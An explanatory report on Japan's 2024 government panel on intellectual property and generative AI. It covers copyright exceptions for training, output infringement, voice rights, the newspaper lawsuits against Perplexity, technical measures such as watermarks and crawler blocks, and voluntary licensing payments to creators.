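# Japan's 2024 report on intellectual property in the AI era: combining law, technical measures and contracts

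## The panel, its task and the report of May 2024

Generative AI systems learn from large collections of text, images, sound or video and produce new material of the same kinds. Much of what they learn from is somebody's intellectual property, such as novels, drawings, news reports and product designs. On 28 May 2024 a Japanese government panel of 13 experts, the Study Group on Intellectual Property Rights in the AI Era (AI時代の知的財産権検討会, 2024), published an interim report on the resulting problems. The panel asked AI developers, AI providers (companies that offer AI systems to users as a service), users and rights holders to combine existing law, technical measures and contracts, and it proposed no new statute. It also set out non-binding expectations for each group.

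### The Headquarters and the ministries

The panel served the Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters, a cabinet-level body headed by the prime minister. Its members are all the cabinet ministers and experts from outside government. Every year since 2003 the Headquarters has adopted a plan setting out what the ministries should do about intellectual property, as the Intellectual Property Basic Act requires. Yamamoto (2023) described this arrangement from inside the secretariat in *知的財産推進計画2023*. The secretariat, a unit of the Cabinet Office, drafts the plan and also ran the panel.

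It does not administer the laws in question. The Agency for Cultural Affairs, part of the education ministry, is responsible for the Copyright Act. The Patent Office handles patents, designs and trademarks, and the economy ministry administers the Unfair Competition Prevention Act, which covers, among other things, trade secrets and the copying of product shapes. AI can raise questions that fall under several of these laws at once. An AI-generated picture of a well-known toy, for example, may involve copyright, design, trademark and unfair competition law, and no single authority can answer all the questions it raises.

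*本検討会の開催趣旨・背景* (2023), the Cabinet Office's background paper for the panel's first meeting, cites a committee report of March 2017. The committee wanted a copyright exception suited to machine learning, and a 2018 amendment created one, Article 30-4, which lets developers analyse works as data without permission. The committee left two harder questions for later: how much a person must contribute before AI output counts as a work, and when output that resembles a training work counts as derived from it.

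The questions became urgent when image generators and ChatGPT arrived. In May 2023 the government's AI Strategy Council listed copyright infringement among seven risks of AI. It advised the government to explain the existing law carefully first and then bring in experts. In June the Headquarters put generative AI among the ten priorities of its 2023 plan and set two tasks: to work out how generative AI relates to copyright, and to decide how patent law should treat inventions that people make with AI or that AI makes alone.

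The interim report covered the panel's patent task in a short, separate chapter. The panel had found no case of AI inventing without human involvement, and it held that the inventor must be a human who contributed creatively to completing the characteristic part of the invention. The Jiji Press news story *AI創作物「人間が発明者」 知財計画に見解反映へ* (2024) led with that conclusion, although the chapter did not change existing patent practice.

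The copyright task, by contrast, grew well beyond its wording in the plan. The official minutes, the Cabinet Office's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第１回）* (2023), record the reasons Nasuno, the head of the secretariat, gave when he opened the first meeting. He said that models now took in text, images and video together, so rights other than copyright also needed attention. He also said that legal analysis alone would not be enough. He wanted the panel to look at technical remedies and at ways of returning revenue to creators, because he thought creative work could not sustain itself without that revenue.

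The panel risked duplicating the work of a subcommittee advising the Agency for Cultural Affairs, which was already studying AI and copyright. Atsushi Okada, a lawyer on the panel, argued against simply leaving copyright to the agency. Okada said that even a refined interpretation of the law would have no practical effect unless AI companies were reasonably transparent and accountable, so the two bodies should keep sharing their results. On copyright, the most disputed legal question, the panel's interim report mostly repeats the subcommittee's interpretation, quoting the paper it published on 15 March 2024. For designs, trademarks and unfair competition, the panel did its own analysis with the responsible ministries taking part.

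### Thirteen members, seven meetings

Toshiya Watanabe, a vice-president of the University of Tokyo, chaired the panel. Six of the 13 members were law professors or practising lawyers. The others included a computer scientist, a researcher on AI governance, managers from the Japanese AI companies ABEJA and Preferred Networks, the head of the content company Cork and a games specialist with his own start-up. The panel heard newspapers, collecting societies and foreign AI companies as witnesses, but none of them had a seat. Officials from the three responsible authorities attended as observers, as did others from the justice, communications and foreign ministries and the competition authority.

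| Meeting | Outside groups and authorities heard | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| 4 October 2023 | None | Purpose and list of issues |
| 18 October 2023 | JASRAC (music copyright society), Japan Intellectual Property Association, AI Picasso (image-generation company) | Discussion of the issues |
| 7 November 2023 | Microsoft Japan, Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association, Patent Office | Additions to the list of issues |
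| 11 December 2023 | Level-5 (game developer), Agency for Cultural Affairs, economy ministry | Consultation results, sorting of issues |
| 26 January 2024 | None | Remaining issues; law, technology and contracts together |
| 21 March 2024 | Agency for Cultural Affairs, economy ministry | Outline of the report |
| 22 April 2024 | None | Draft report |

The meetings were open to anyone who registered. The secretariat published minutes and papers, except for Microsoft Japan's slides, which it withheld at the company's request, according to the chair's opening remarks in the Cabinet Office's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第３回）* (2023).

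The day after the first meeting, the secretariat opened a public consultation, which ran until 5 November 2023 and drew 1,133 submissions. (A separate consultation in early 2024, on that year's intellectual property plan, drew 3,106, of which about nine in ten concerned AI.) An open consultation shows what worries the people who respond, but is a poor guide to how opinion divides nationally. Respondents complained that AI companies got a free ride on other people's labour, and that models imitated artists' styles and cloned voices. The panel added all these issues to its agenda in response, even though intellectual property law does not protect labour, style or voice as such.

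Organisations disagreed most sharply about whether to change the law. The Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association wanted an early amendment. In its *ＡＩ時代における知的財産権に関する意見* (2023), it argued that Article 30-4 was written before anyone foresaw such capable AI systems, and that copyright owners should at least be able to refuse the use of their works for training, or developers should have to ask permission. The Japan Electronics and Information Technology Industries Association saw no need for an amendment. Its *AI時代における知的財産権に関する意見* (2023) said that Article 30-4 had greatly helped AI development in Japan, and that many uses of AI, such as in manufacturing, might not raise the creators' concerns at all.

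The course the panel eventually took is closest to a third submission, from the Japan Intellectual Property Association. In its *「AI時代における知的財産権に関する意見の募集について」への意見* (2023), the association argued that binding rules take too long to pass and bring into force in a field that changes this fast. It preferred guidelines and technical arrangements, and wanted the authorities to clarify existing law before any decision to amend it. The newspapers had also asked for a clearer reading of Article 30-4 as a stopgap, and the subcommittee's paper of March 2024 partly provided one.

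### Three viewpoints and two stages

The panel adopted three guiding viewpoints. The first is industrial competitiveness, meaning that the development, supply and use of generative AI should create value across many industries and strengthen Japan's economy. The second is that AI technology should progress while intellectual property is protected, taking into account conditions five to ten years ahead. The third is that Japanese measures should take account of trends abroad, because AI crosses borders easily.

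The panel first argued over the wording of the second viewpoint. The secretariat's draft referred to a "balance" between promoting AI and protecting rights. Koji Okumura, a law professor, objected that this made the two seem opposed, when people were already using AI to create new works. Okada had the same worry. Yoshiyuki Tamura, also a law professor, proposed a sentence without the word and added that competitiveness was the real goal and the second viewpoint a way of reaching it. The final text drops "balance" and follows Tamura's sentence closely. It does not explicitly rank competitiveness above the second viewpoint, but lists it first.

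The disagreement over wording was also about policy. If protection and progress are rivals, somebody has to decide how much of one to give up for the other, and that is normally a legislature's job. The panel took the view that they can support each other, for instance through paid licences for good data, which makes it sensible to begin with voluntary cooperation. Whether rights holders gain enough from cooperation to share that view is a factual question that the choice of wording could not settle.

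Members differed slightly on the international viewpoint. Okada wanted Japan to lead the debate as well as follow it. Kiyoshi Shin, the games specialist, reported a more practical concern from studios, which sell their games worldwide and worried that work lawful under Japan's permissive rules might not be lawful in Europe and the United States.

The panel divided the life of a generative AI system into two stages to keep the legal questions apart. In the training stage, a developer gathers raw data, cleans and labels it, and runs a program that adjusts the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers, until the output is close to what the developer wants. In the generation and use stage, a user types an instruction, the model produces a text, picture or sound, and the user may then publish or sell it. Different legal tests apply to the two stages, often to different people, so copying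 a novel into a training set may be lawful even if selling a generated story that resembles the novel is an infringement.

### Three means, each with limits

The panel argues that law, technology and contracts can each deal with some of the risks, but each has limits, so the three must be applied together. The Japanese phrase for this, *sanmi ittai* ("three in one"), is also the term for the Christian Trinity. The Cabinet Office's digest of opinions, *第１回及び第２回検討会における主な意見*, shows that a member used the phrase at one of the first two meetings. By May 2024 it had become the frame for the whole report.

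Members had acknowledged that law, technical measures and contracts all have limits. One said that the law has no power over development abroad and that enforcement is also limited. Copyright also does not protect against output that copies only an artist's style. A website can use a robots.txt file to specify what crawlers (automated collection programs) may fetch, but Naoaki Okazaki, the panel's computer scientist, pointed out that anyone can write a crawler that ignores it. Contracts work only between parties who want one, and a licence loses much of its value if crawlers can collect the same works from a pirate site.

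The argument for combining law, technical measures and contracts is that one can work where another fails. At the first meeting, Tamura said that the law should apply where a crawler ignores a technical refusal. The panel extended this idea to all three means. In its view, they complement one another on the basis of a correct understanding of the law, and their relationship keeps changing with technology, contract practice and society.

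This argument is persuasive where the gaps in law, technical measures and contracts lie in different places, but weaker where they overlap. A developer that trains its model abroad, ignores robots.txt and sees no reason to pay for a licence may escape all three, at least in the training stage, so combining them does not help much against it.

### Legal status and the question of legislation

The panel stated on the cover of the interim report that its contents are not binding, reflect the panel's views at the time of publication and are not a definitive legal assessment. The measures it "expects" of developers and others are also not binding, and a company that carries them out gains no assurance that it has acted lawfully. At the first meeting, Okada had raised the possibility of giving companies with suitable safeguards some exemption from liability, but the panel did not attach any exemption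 to its measures.

The panel proposed no statute and drafted no amendment, but it did not decide against legislation. It left further work on each law to the authority responsible for it, and said that it would resume discussion if a question arose that cut across several laws. The schedule that officials drew up before the panel existed, in the Cabinet Office's *「ＡＩ時代の知的財産権検討会（仮称）」の開催について* (2023), was also tentative. It ends with guidelines to be drawn up with the ministries, followed by a question mark.

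The panel continued after the report, as the provision for further meetings allowed. The secretariat later reissued its founding paper, *「AI時代の知的財産権検討会」の開催について* (2023), with a membership list dated 24 October 2025. Watanabe was still chair, 12 of the original 13 members remained, and the justice ministry's civil affairs bureau had joined the observers. When the government acted on transparency, in the Principles Code of August 2026, it again chose a non-binding text.

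## Existing law: what needs permission and what does not

Under Japan's Copyright Act, anyone who copies, adapts or transmits somebody else's work needs permission unless an exception applies. Loading a novel into a computer to train a model is copying, even if the file never leaves the company. Whether the developer needs the novelist's permission therefore depends mainly on the exception in Article 30-4. The panel's report follows the interpretation of that article in the copyright subcommittee's March 2024 paper, known in English as the General Understanding.

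Ueno's *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan*, an article by a law professor who sat on the subcommittee, describes how its members argued over individual words. The public sent 24,938 comments on the draft. The General Understanding is guidance, and the courts have the final say. Still, Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a legal guide whose Japanese chapters come from the law firm Abe, Ikubo & Katayama, describes it as practitioners' main standard of interpretation.

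### Training: purpose and harm

Article 30-4 allows people to use a work in any way, to the extent necessary, if their purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses or to let others enjoy them. It lists data analysis as an example. The exception is broad by international standards. As Chambers explains, it covers commercial development, lets a developer annotate works and pass a finished dataset to others, and does not require lawful access to the works. Owners cannot opt out, as they can under European Union rules on commercial data mining. Japan introduced a narrower version in 2009, before any other country.

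The first test is whether the developer has an enjoyment purpose. If so, Article 30-4 does not apply, even if the developer also has an analytical purpose. The subcommittee's main example is further training, in which a developer trains an existing model on additional works. A developer who does this with a manga artist's pages so that the model will reproduce all or part of the drawings needs the artist's permission.

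A developer may train a model on a small set of works without intending to reproduce them, and the works may still strongly influence its output. The subcommittee held that whether the developer needs permission depends on the facts. The developer needs it if their aim can be judged to be output in which people directly perceive the creative expression of the training works.

Purpose is difficult to prove. Under the General Understanding, output that overlaps with a work in the training data does not ordinarily show that the developer had an enjoyment purpose, but overlaps that occur "remarkably frequently" may count as evidence of one. The December 2023 draft lacked the word "remarkably". Ueno had it added, warning that companies might otherwise conclude they had to prevent frequent overlaps or lose the Article 30-4 exception altogether.

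Some specialists reject the test itself. They argue that data analysis should always qualify, because the Act lists it as an example of use without enjoyment. Ueno replies that a separate provision, Article 47-5, already deals with analysis that leads to some display of the original, and would have little reason to exist if Article 30-4 covered such cases too. Yasuyuki Echi, a scholar who disagrees with Ueno, thinks creators could still have a remedy, because training aimed at one creator's works may fail the second test.

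That test is the unreasonable-harm proviso. Everyone on the subcommittee accepted one application of it: a developer may not freely copy a database sold for data analysis, because copying it takes away the sales for which it was made. In some circumstances, the proviso can also cover a database not yet on sale if its owner blocks crawlers. Ueno stresses that a newspaper relying on this protection for its database must show creativity in how it selected or arranged the articles, and that the developer's collection must reproduce that creativity. Even then, the proviso does not make the copying an infringement of each article.

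The subcommittee disagreed about models that are trained on one creator's work and then produce large amounts of work in the same style. Most members thought the proviso did not apply if the output shared only style or ideas, even if it reduced demand for the creator's own work. A minority thought that an owner's "interests" might extend beyond losses from infringement, so lost demand could count. According to Ueno, this was the only minority view that the paper recorded in the main text rather than in a footnote.

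Ueno sides with the majority. He argues that copyright does not protect style, so competition in style does not harm an interest that copyright protects. He compares it to reverse engineering a computer program, which Article 30-4 permits although the resulting program may compete with the original. The comparison is good, and under his reading the proviso still covers some cases, such as copying a database made for analysis, where the owner loses a sale even if the model never outputs any of the database. But his reading leaves an illustrator who loses commissions without a copyright claim, unless the illustrator can show that creative expression was copied along with the style.

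### Answers based on retrieved documents

Many AI services answer users' questions from documents they look up, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Such a service may first copy articles into a searchable database. If it copies them in order to output their creative expression, the copying has an enjoyment purpose and Article 30-4 does not cover it.

The service may still be able to rely on Article 47-5, which allows "minor" use of a work incidental to a computerised search or analysis. The Act sets no percentage. Whether a use is minor depends on the proportion of the work used, the amount, how precisely the service displays it, and similar factors. Ueno gives the example of a plagiarism checker that shows the matching passages alongside its result. The article also covers the necessary preparatory copying. But the display must accompany the search or analysis, so a service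 whose main purpose is to supply the original expression does not qualify. A service that goes beyond minor use generally needs permission.

Whether an AI answer needs a news publisher's permission depends largely on whether it takes the article's wording or only its information. An answer that quotes one line and links to the article resembles an ordinary search result, while one that reproduces most of the article probably exceeds what Article 47-5 allows. Copyright does not protect facts, so an answer that restates them in new words may not need to rely on Article 47-5, even if readers then have no reason to visit the newspaper's site.

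### Output: similarity, reliance and the company's share

A user who publishes a model's output infringes copyright if the output is similar to an existing work and relies on it, and no exception applies. Courts judge similarity by whether people can perceive the essential features of the older work's expression in the new one. The subcommittee saw no reason to judge similarity differently for AI output than for human work.

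Reliance was harder to adapt to AI. A person who independently draws the same picture as someone else does not infringe. Courts usually infer reliance from the chance to see the earlier work or from a very close resemblance. With AI, the user may never have seen a work that the model learned from. The 2017 committee report left open whether this counts as reliance. Some commentators then argued that it does not, because a work broken up into a model's parameters remains there only as ideas. Others replied that people could then use AI to copy works without liability, or falsely claim to have used it.

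The subcommittee came down closer to the second group:

- If the user knew the work, for instance by uploading it or putting its title in the instruction, there is reliance.
- If the user did not know the work but the model had trained on it, courts would ordinarily presume reliance.
- The user can rebut that presumption by showing that technical safeguards keep the training work's expression out of the output.

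This puts innocent users at some risk. Someone who asks for a detective cat in a raincoat and posts a picture that closely resembles a published character they have never seen may infringe. As Chambers notes, a court can order such a user to stop without finding fault, but damages require intent or negligence. The user will seldom have the evidence to rebut the presumption, since the developer knows the training data and the safeguards. This is one reason disclosure of training data became a policy question.

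The user is normally the infringer, because the user carries out the act. But Japanese courts can hold another party responsible if they judge that party to be the real actor, and the subcommittee listed four factors for AI developers and providers. A company is more likely to be liable if its system often produces infringing material, or if the company knows that similar output is probable and does nothing to prevent it. Preventive measures make liability less likely. The company is also less likely to be liable if its system does not often produce infringing material, even when a user deliberately asks for a copy.

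Article 30-4 does not require lawful access, so knowingly collecting training data from a pirate site does not automatically put the training outside the exception. It does count against the developer if the model later produces infringing output. A developer whose model never does so may therefore face no copyright liability for having used the site.

The four factors give companies a legal reason to install filters, but filters don't guarantee protection from liability. Chambers notes that Japan has no general safe harbour for model providers. In its view, courts would not ordinarily order a company to delete a trained model, but might if the model were highly likely to produce infringing material.

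Copying someone else's AI output may not need permission. Copyright protects such output only if a person made a creative contribution, for example by giving detailed instructions about its expression or by checking results and revising the instructions. A long prompt that conveys only ideas does not count as a creative contribution, nor does a large number of attempts in itself.

### The other laws

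For the remaining laws, the panel mostly applied the existing tests unchanged. It had difficulty imagining any AI-specific factor in judging whether designs or trademarks are similar.

| Right or rule | Does training infringe? | Does using the output infringe? | Is reliance required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered designs | No | Yes, if a business uses the same or a similar design for the same or a similar article | No |
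| Registered trademarks | No | Yes, if used as a mark for the same or similar goods or services | No |
| Unfair competition: well-known names and marks | No | Yes, if it causes confusion with a well-known mark, or if a business uses a famous one as its own | No |
| Unfair competition: product shapes | No | Yes, if the business supplies a product of substantially identical shape | Yes |
| Trade secrets and data shared with limited access | Possibly, depending on how the developer obtained and used the data | Possibly, if the output contains the protected data or its substantial equivalent | No |
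| Likeness (personal interest) | Possibly, if the use exceeds what a person must tolerate in society | Possibly, on the same test | Not part of the test |
| Publicity (commercial value of a name or likeness) | Possibly, if the sole aim is to exploit its power to attract customers | Possibly, on the same test | Not part of the test |

Design and trademark law restrict AI training less than copyright law does, but they can restrict output more. A manufacturer that sells an AI-designed lamp can infringe a registered design even if its staff had never seen that design and the model was not trained on it.

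Some registered designs are screen images, such as icons, and generating one may itself count as using the design. A company can also lose trade secret protection for information by typing it into an outside AI service that owes no duty of confidentiality. The panel left open whether large numbers of published AI images will make it harder for human designers to show that a design is new.

### Style and labour

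Copyright covers only creative expression, so it does not protect labour or style. But the line between style and expression is not always clear. A small body of work by one artist may share recognisable creative expression as well as a style, and the ordinary copyright tests then apply to training on those works and to the output. The Unfair Competition Prevention Act protects some products of labour, such as certain databases, but not labour itself.

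Under general tort law, a court can still award damages for harm to an interest that no specific statute protects. In 2005 the Intellectual Property High Court awarded damages to the *Yomiuri Shimbun* after another company copied its online headlines and distributed them to about 20,000 websites. The court denied the headlines copyright but found the copying unlawful because the newspaper had put work into them and sold them separately, while its competitor had copied them repeatedly, for profit and while they were fresh.

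A 2011 Supreme Court judgment on North Korean films, which Japanese copyright law did not protect, made such claims harder. The Court held that using an unprotected work is a tort only if it harms a legally protected interest other than the interest in exploiting the work, which the Copyright Act already regulates. It reasoned that the Act sets the limits of exclusive rights in order to reconcile them with the public's freedom in cultural life.

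The panel set out two ways to read the judgment and did not choose between them. On the broad reading, using something that intellectual property law leaves unprotected is generally not a tort. On the narrow reading, the Court dealt only with works excluded by Article 6, which specifies the works Japan protects, and did not address things that are not works, such as a bare headline.

The broad reading seems more persuasive for style, since copyright leaves ideas free for much the same reason the Court gave. A claim based on labour is more likely to succeed where a competitor takes a business's product wholesale, as in the headlines case. Neither offers creators much certainty, and the panel pointed them towards contracts and technical barriers instead.

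### Voice

A voice has more protection than a style, but that protection is partial and spread across several rights. Performers have rights in their recorded performances but not in the sound of their voice, and Article 30-4 allows training on performances as well. A sound can be a trademark, but courts would compare the sounds and words of the marks, not the voices. The panel also doubted that the right to one's likeness covers voice, because the leading judgments define that right in terms of face and figure.

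According to the report, the right of publicity is a more promising way to protect voices. The Supreme Court recognised that right in 2012, and the official commentary on the judgment includes voice among the attributes it covers. A company may therefore infringe by selling a cloned voice for people to listen to, attaching it to goods to make them stand out, or using it in advertising. The right helps well-known voice actors most, because an actor whose voice does not yet attract customers has little to claim under it.

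The government has since widened the analysis. According to Chambers, a 2025 economy ministry paper suggested that posting a song in a cloned voice could be unfair competition if consumers widely recognise the voice as identifying somebody's goods or business. Labelling the recording as AI-generated weakens the claim because it makes confusion less likely. In August 2026 a Justice Ministry study group went further than the panel had, concluding that voice falls under both the right of publicity and the right to one's likeness. The right to one's likeness could help people who are not famous, although damages are in principle limited to compensation for mental distress.

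All this interprets existing law. The government's intellectual property plan of June 2026 called for guidelines on imitated voices and for continued discussion of whether binding legislation is needed, including an amendment to the Unfair Competition Prevention Act. According to Jiji Press' *Japan to Draw Up Rules to Protect Intellectual Property in AI Age* (2026), the government will also consider what civil remedies victims of infringement should have. The Justice Ministry report provided only guidance, so whether to amend the Act is still undecided.

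### What the courts have tested

The most important test so far began in 2025, when Japanese newspapers sued Perplexity, an American company that answers questions using web searches. The Yomiuri Shimbun group brought one case, and the *Asahi Shimbun* and the *Nikkei* jointly brought another. They asked the Tokyo District Court for injunctions and damages for copyright infringement and unfair competition. They allege, among other things, that Perplexity used paywalled articles and ignored robots.txt. According to Chambers, both suits were still pending in early September 2026 and are the first to directly test the unreasonable-harm proviso and tort liability in this setting.

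The claims may survive even though the company is American, because Japanese copyright law applies in principle where the exploitation takes place in Japan. The judges may have to decide how much of an article counts as "minor", and whether tort law protects a newspaper's labour after the 2011 judgment. They are less likely to settle how reliance works when a user has never seen the original, because a service that retrieves an article clearly relies on it.

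Chambers finds few if any Japanese decisions on models that memorise training works or on when AI output is too similar to an existing work, and little case law on when a company is liable for what its users generate. Outside copyright, the Intellectual Property High Court confirmed one of the panel's positions in January 2025, when it ruled that a patent application cannot name an AI system as the inventor.

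## Technical measures and contracts: protecting and paying creators

Article 30-4 lets developers train on most published works without asking or paying, so creators who want to keep their work out of training or earn money from it depend largely on technical measures and contracts. The panel reviewed five kinds of technical measure: labels on AI output, filters, barriers against crawlers, image noise that disrupts training, and methods of tracing or removing training data. All five can help, but the panel found a weakness in each.

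### Labels and filters

A company can label AI output with a watermark, which is a signal hidden in the picture or sound itself, or with metadata, which is a record attached to the file that can show which tool made it and when someone edited it. By May 2024, Google DeepMind had released a test version of an image watermark called SynthID, and Adobe was attaching metadata to everything its Firefly generator produced. The European Union's AI Act, approved that month, requires providers to make AI output detectable by machines.

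Respondents to the panel's consultation pointed out that people can strip such marks from a file. The panel added that views could differ on what should count as AI output and who should label it. Some companies instead offered software to detect AI output from the content alone. Skeb, a site where people commission illustrations, had adopted one such detector, but the panel warned that slight changes to a picture could defeat these tools. Wacom, which makes drawing tablets, was testing a way to label human work instead, using a tiny mark that links a picture to a record of how the artist made it. Labelling AI output or human work helps buyers who want human work, but it doesn't keep that work out of AI training.

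Filters block certain instructions or check output against existing works. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 image generator, for example, blocked requests for images in the style of a living artist. That went further than copyright law, which does not protect style, although the panel wondered how complete the coverage was and on what date an artist had to be living. Filters that measure similarity compare appearance, while courts ask whether two works share creative expression, so a filter may block a lawful picture and pass an infringing one. It can also check only against works that were in its index on a given date.

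### Barriers against training

A website can use a robots.txt file to refuse particular crawlers by name, as the *New York Times* began doing with OpenAI's in August 2023. Crawlers can easily ignore the file, and it has no effect on copies uploaded to other sites. The website's operator controls the file, so an illustrator who posts on a large platform usually cannot change it.

A newer standard, Really Simple Licensing, lets a website publish machine-readable terms and is meant to automate consent and payment as well. The publishing platform note, which hosts work by writers and other creators, became the first Japanese platform to partner with the group behind the standard in December 2025. Reddit and Yahoo had already joined. Sites that would otherwise refuse crawlers could use the standard to offer them paid access, but crawlers that ignore robots.txt can presumably ignore these terms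 too.

Password logins give stronger legal protection, because bypassing one can be a crime under the law on unauthorised computer access. The copyright subcommittee left open whether they also count as protective technologies under the Copyright Act.

Artists can defend their own work by adding noise to their images. Glaze, from the University of Chicago, and Mist, from a team in China, alter a picture so that a model trained on it misreads its features and cannot easily imitate the artist. Both were research tools in 2024. The panel warned that malicious use of noise to disrupt a developer's business could be a crime, but it also listed noise among the measures rights holders might take, so ordinary self-defence is presumably acceptable. According to the secretariat's November 2024 guide for rights holders, whether noise blocks imitation of style or only of particular expression depends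 on the tool.

Creators have fewer options once training is over. Researchers had begun to estimate which training images contributed to a given output, but only a model's developer could do this. Everyone else depended on the developer to disclose what it had used. The Principles Code now calls for companies to provide an outline of their training data, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data* (2026), but an artist may not be able to tell from an outline whether a particular drawing was included.

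Removing a work from a trained model was harder still, because a developer generally had to train the model again without it. Researchers had shown that a little extra training could stop an image model from producing a chosen concept, but this does not undo the original use of the work. The panel was not ready to say that companies should bear the cost of retraining, and left the question open until the technology improved.

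### Why payment stayed voluntary

The panel considered whether developers should have to make a uniform payment for training, and found this hard to justify. Copyright exceptions such as Article 30-4 cover uses that the legislature judged would not ordinarily harm owners' interests, so it is difficult to explain in theory why developers should have to pay for them. In practice, a developer that has gathered huge amounts of data indiscriminately would have to identify every owner and divide the money fairly, which some respondents to the consultation called unrealistic.

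The practical difficulty is real, but the theoretical argument depends on the legislature having judged harm correctly. An illustrator who has lost commissions to a model will dispute that judgement, and if the legislature came to agree, it could attach a payment to the exception. The panel's argument is therefore stronger as an account of why the present law does not require payment than as a reason not to change the law.

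The panel saw no such difficulty with voluntary payment. Article 521 of the Civil Code lets parties decide the content of a contract within the limits of the law. The panel reasoned that an agreement to pay for good data does not weaken Article 30-4 and does not normally offend public policy, so it is valid even if the developer could have used the works for free. When the draft came out, The Japan News' *Government panel in Japan to urge protections for intellectual property* (2024) reported this as meaning that creators "could demand compensation". Creators can ask for payment, but the developer is free to refuse.

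### Four routes to income

The panel put most weight on the sale of data for further training. A rights holder prepares a clean set of works, and a developer pays for it to adapt a model to a particular purpose. Sometimes the developer needs permission because it has an enjoyment purpose, but the panel stressed that a sale is possible whether or not permission is needed.

Creators can also build models from their own work and sell access to them. One respondent to the consultation compared an artist's technique and style to a mould made over a lifetime, and wanted the artist to be the one who profits from it. The panel was cautious about this approach because many creators distrust generative AI. Some performers have since adopted it, and the 2026 intellectual property plan mentions AI voice services offered by well-known voice actors.

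A third possible return to creators is that they use AI to produce more or better work. Some respondents thought this the best return, and others thought it premature. "Return" is an odd word for it, since the AI company pays nothing to the people whose works trained the model, and creators may even have to pay for a subscription.

Finally, creators who think their rights have been infringed can go to court or use mediation. Japan's intellectual property mediation service puts cases before a judge and experienced lawyers or patent attorneys, and is quicker and more flexible than a lawsuit. But mediation offers little to a creator whose work a developer has used lawfully. The secretariat's guide lists the other three routes but not this one.

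The panel's most concrete example of payment came from a January 2024 report in the *Nikkei*. Amana Images, a Tokyo stock photography company, planned a generator for Japanese-style pictures. The company would build it by further training a model from Bria, an Israeli company, on photographs taken in Japan. For each picture generated, Bria's system could identify roughly 100 to 300 training images that had contributed to it, and Amana Images would pass part of the fee to the owners of those photographs.

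This deals with the problem of whom to pay, but the payments may be very small. In a hypothetical case where a customer pays ¥100 for a picture and 200 photographers split half of it equally, each receives a quarter of a yen. A photographer's work would have to be used a great many times before the income mattered.

### One archive in four situations

Suppose a publisher has 30,000 gardening articles online and a developer wants to train a general language model on them. The developer does not want to reproduce the articles, so the training has no enjoyment purpose.

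If the archive is open, the developer may copy all of it for training without permission. The publisher cannot charge for the right to train, but it can sell clean files with reliable dates and plant names, and new articles as they appear. It can also license uses that Article 30-4 doesn't cover, such as a gardening assistant that answers questions with long extracts.

**The archive is closed to crawlers, and the publisher also sells it as a database for AI training.** The unreasonable-harm proviso is relevant here. The subcommittee reasoned that a developer who evades a block and collects large numbers of articles may damage the market for such a database, even one not yet on sale, if the owner's past sales or similar facts suggest that it will be. This database is already on sale, so the publisher's case is stronger. The developer probably needs a licence, which the publisher can sell along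 with the data.

The database must still be creative in its selection or arrangement, which a complete archive in date order might not be. The panel's summary omits this condition and states only that preparing a paid database brings training within the proviso, which could lead a publisher to overestimate its legal position. Blocking crawlers would probably not be enough either if the publisher has no database on sale or planned. The subcommittee also wanted publishers to announce existing and planned databases, so that developers would know when they were at risk. The *New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and the *Guardian* already combined blocking with database sales.

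If the archive is behind a password, the developer may not break in, so the publisher can sell access whether or not copyright law allows training on it. The archive may also qualify for protection under the Unfair Competition Prevention Act as data shared with limited access, if the publisher supplies it to particular customers and has accumulated a substantial amount of data. A single article would usually be too little, and the protection does not apply if the same database is openly available elsewhere.

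A developer that buys an ordinary subscription is harder to deal with. The publisher can forbid AI training in its terms, and the secretariat's guide says rights holders can bring civil claims over breaches of such terms. But lawyers disagree about whether a contract can override a copyright exception, so the ban might not be enforceable where Article 30-4 applies.

If a pirate site has copied a publisher's archive, the publisher's robots.txt file and password don't protect those copies. Article 30-4 may still cover training on them, though a developer that knew where they came from takes some risk. If the pirates copied the licensed database as a whole, the publisher could still try to rely on the article's proviso, since the harm to its sales is the same. Otherwise, the publisher can offer the developer little beyond cleaner and more up-to-date files. The panel therefore wanted stronger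 enforcement against pirate sites. It had heard that models were undoubtedly being trained on Japanese manga partly from such sites abroad.

### Why pay for what is free?

The four situations suggest that publishers have the most to sell where they control access to their work, and the least where it is already widely available online. This is a serious problem for a policy built on voluntary payment, because developers that can lawfully use a work for free need some reason to pay for it.

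The panel's main answer was that paid data is better. There is some evidence that developers can manage on licensed data alone. According to PetaPixel's *Ethical AI Image Generator Bria Releases Next-Gen Model* (2025), Bria trained its latest image model entirely on licensed material, and the model performs comparably to leading rivals such as Flux with fewer parameters. But matching rivals that use scraped data doesn't show that paying produces a better model. A developer mainly interested in cost could still choose to scrape data for general training. The quality argument is more convincing for specialised work, where a developer may want medical or financial texts that it cannot easily find or check itself.

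Blocking and the proviso provide the other reasons. Together they work reasonably well for a publisher with a large, organised archive, but they do much less for a freelance illustrator with 200 drawings on a social media platform, who cannot set the platform's crawler rules and has no database that anyone would buy.

The illustrator is also in a weak position to negotiate, because leaving out one illustrator's work does almost no harm to a general model. The panel acknowledged that rights holders and AI companies may have unequal bargaining power, but it recommended only that they thoroughly discuss the scope of the rights and the conditions on output and write them down clearly. Clear terms prevent misunderstandings but don't raise the price the illustrator is paid.

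Even publishers with content to license may hesitate, because the resulting AI service could cost them more in subscription revenue than the licence fee brings in. Satoshi Narihara, a legal scholar at Kyushu University, points out in *生成 AI とメディアのエコシステム構築に向けた法的課題* that generative AI can compete with the media that supply its data, although it can also help them report more efficiently.

### What the deals have paid

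The clearest Japanese figures come from a trial by the platform note, described in *AI学習でクリエイターに新たな収益の機会を提供* (2025). Note supplied creators' work to AI companies for training and passed on the proceeds. More than 1,200 people took part and shared just over ¥5 million. Payments depended on how useful the writing was for training, judged by its structure, expression and expertise, as well as its readership. The largest payment exceeded ¥400,000, but the average was about ¥4,000.

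Creators can be paid, and specialists can earn a noticeable sum, but most participants in this first trial earned closer to the price of a meal out. Later prices may be higher, but these figures give no reason to expect that training fees will soon support a writing career.

In a larger project, the economy ministry and a state research funding agency selected note in December 2025 to build a database of licensed material from publishers, academic societies and online media, for retrieving documents when a user asks a question. The project has a year and a budget of up to ¥1.5 billion, according to note's *経済産業省およびNEDOが実施する生成AI開発推進プロジェクト「GENIAC」に採択* (2025). That maximum is about 300 times what the trial paid out, but the money is for development, not for creators.

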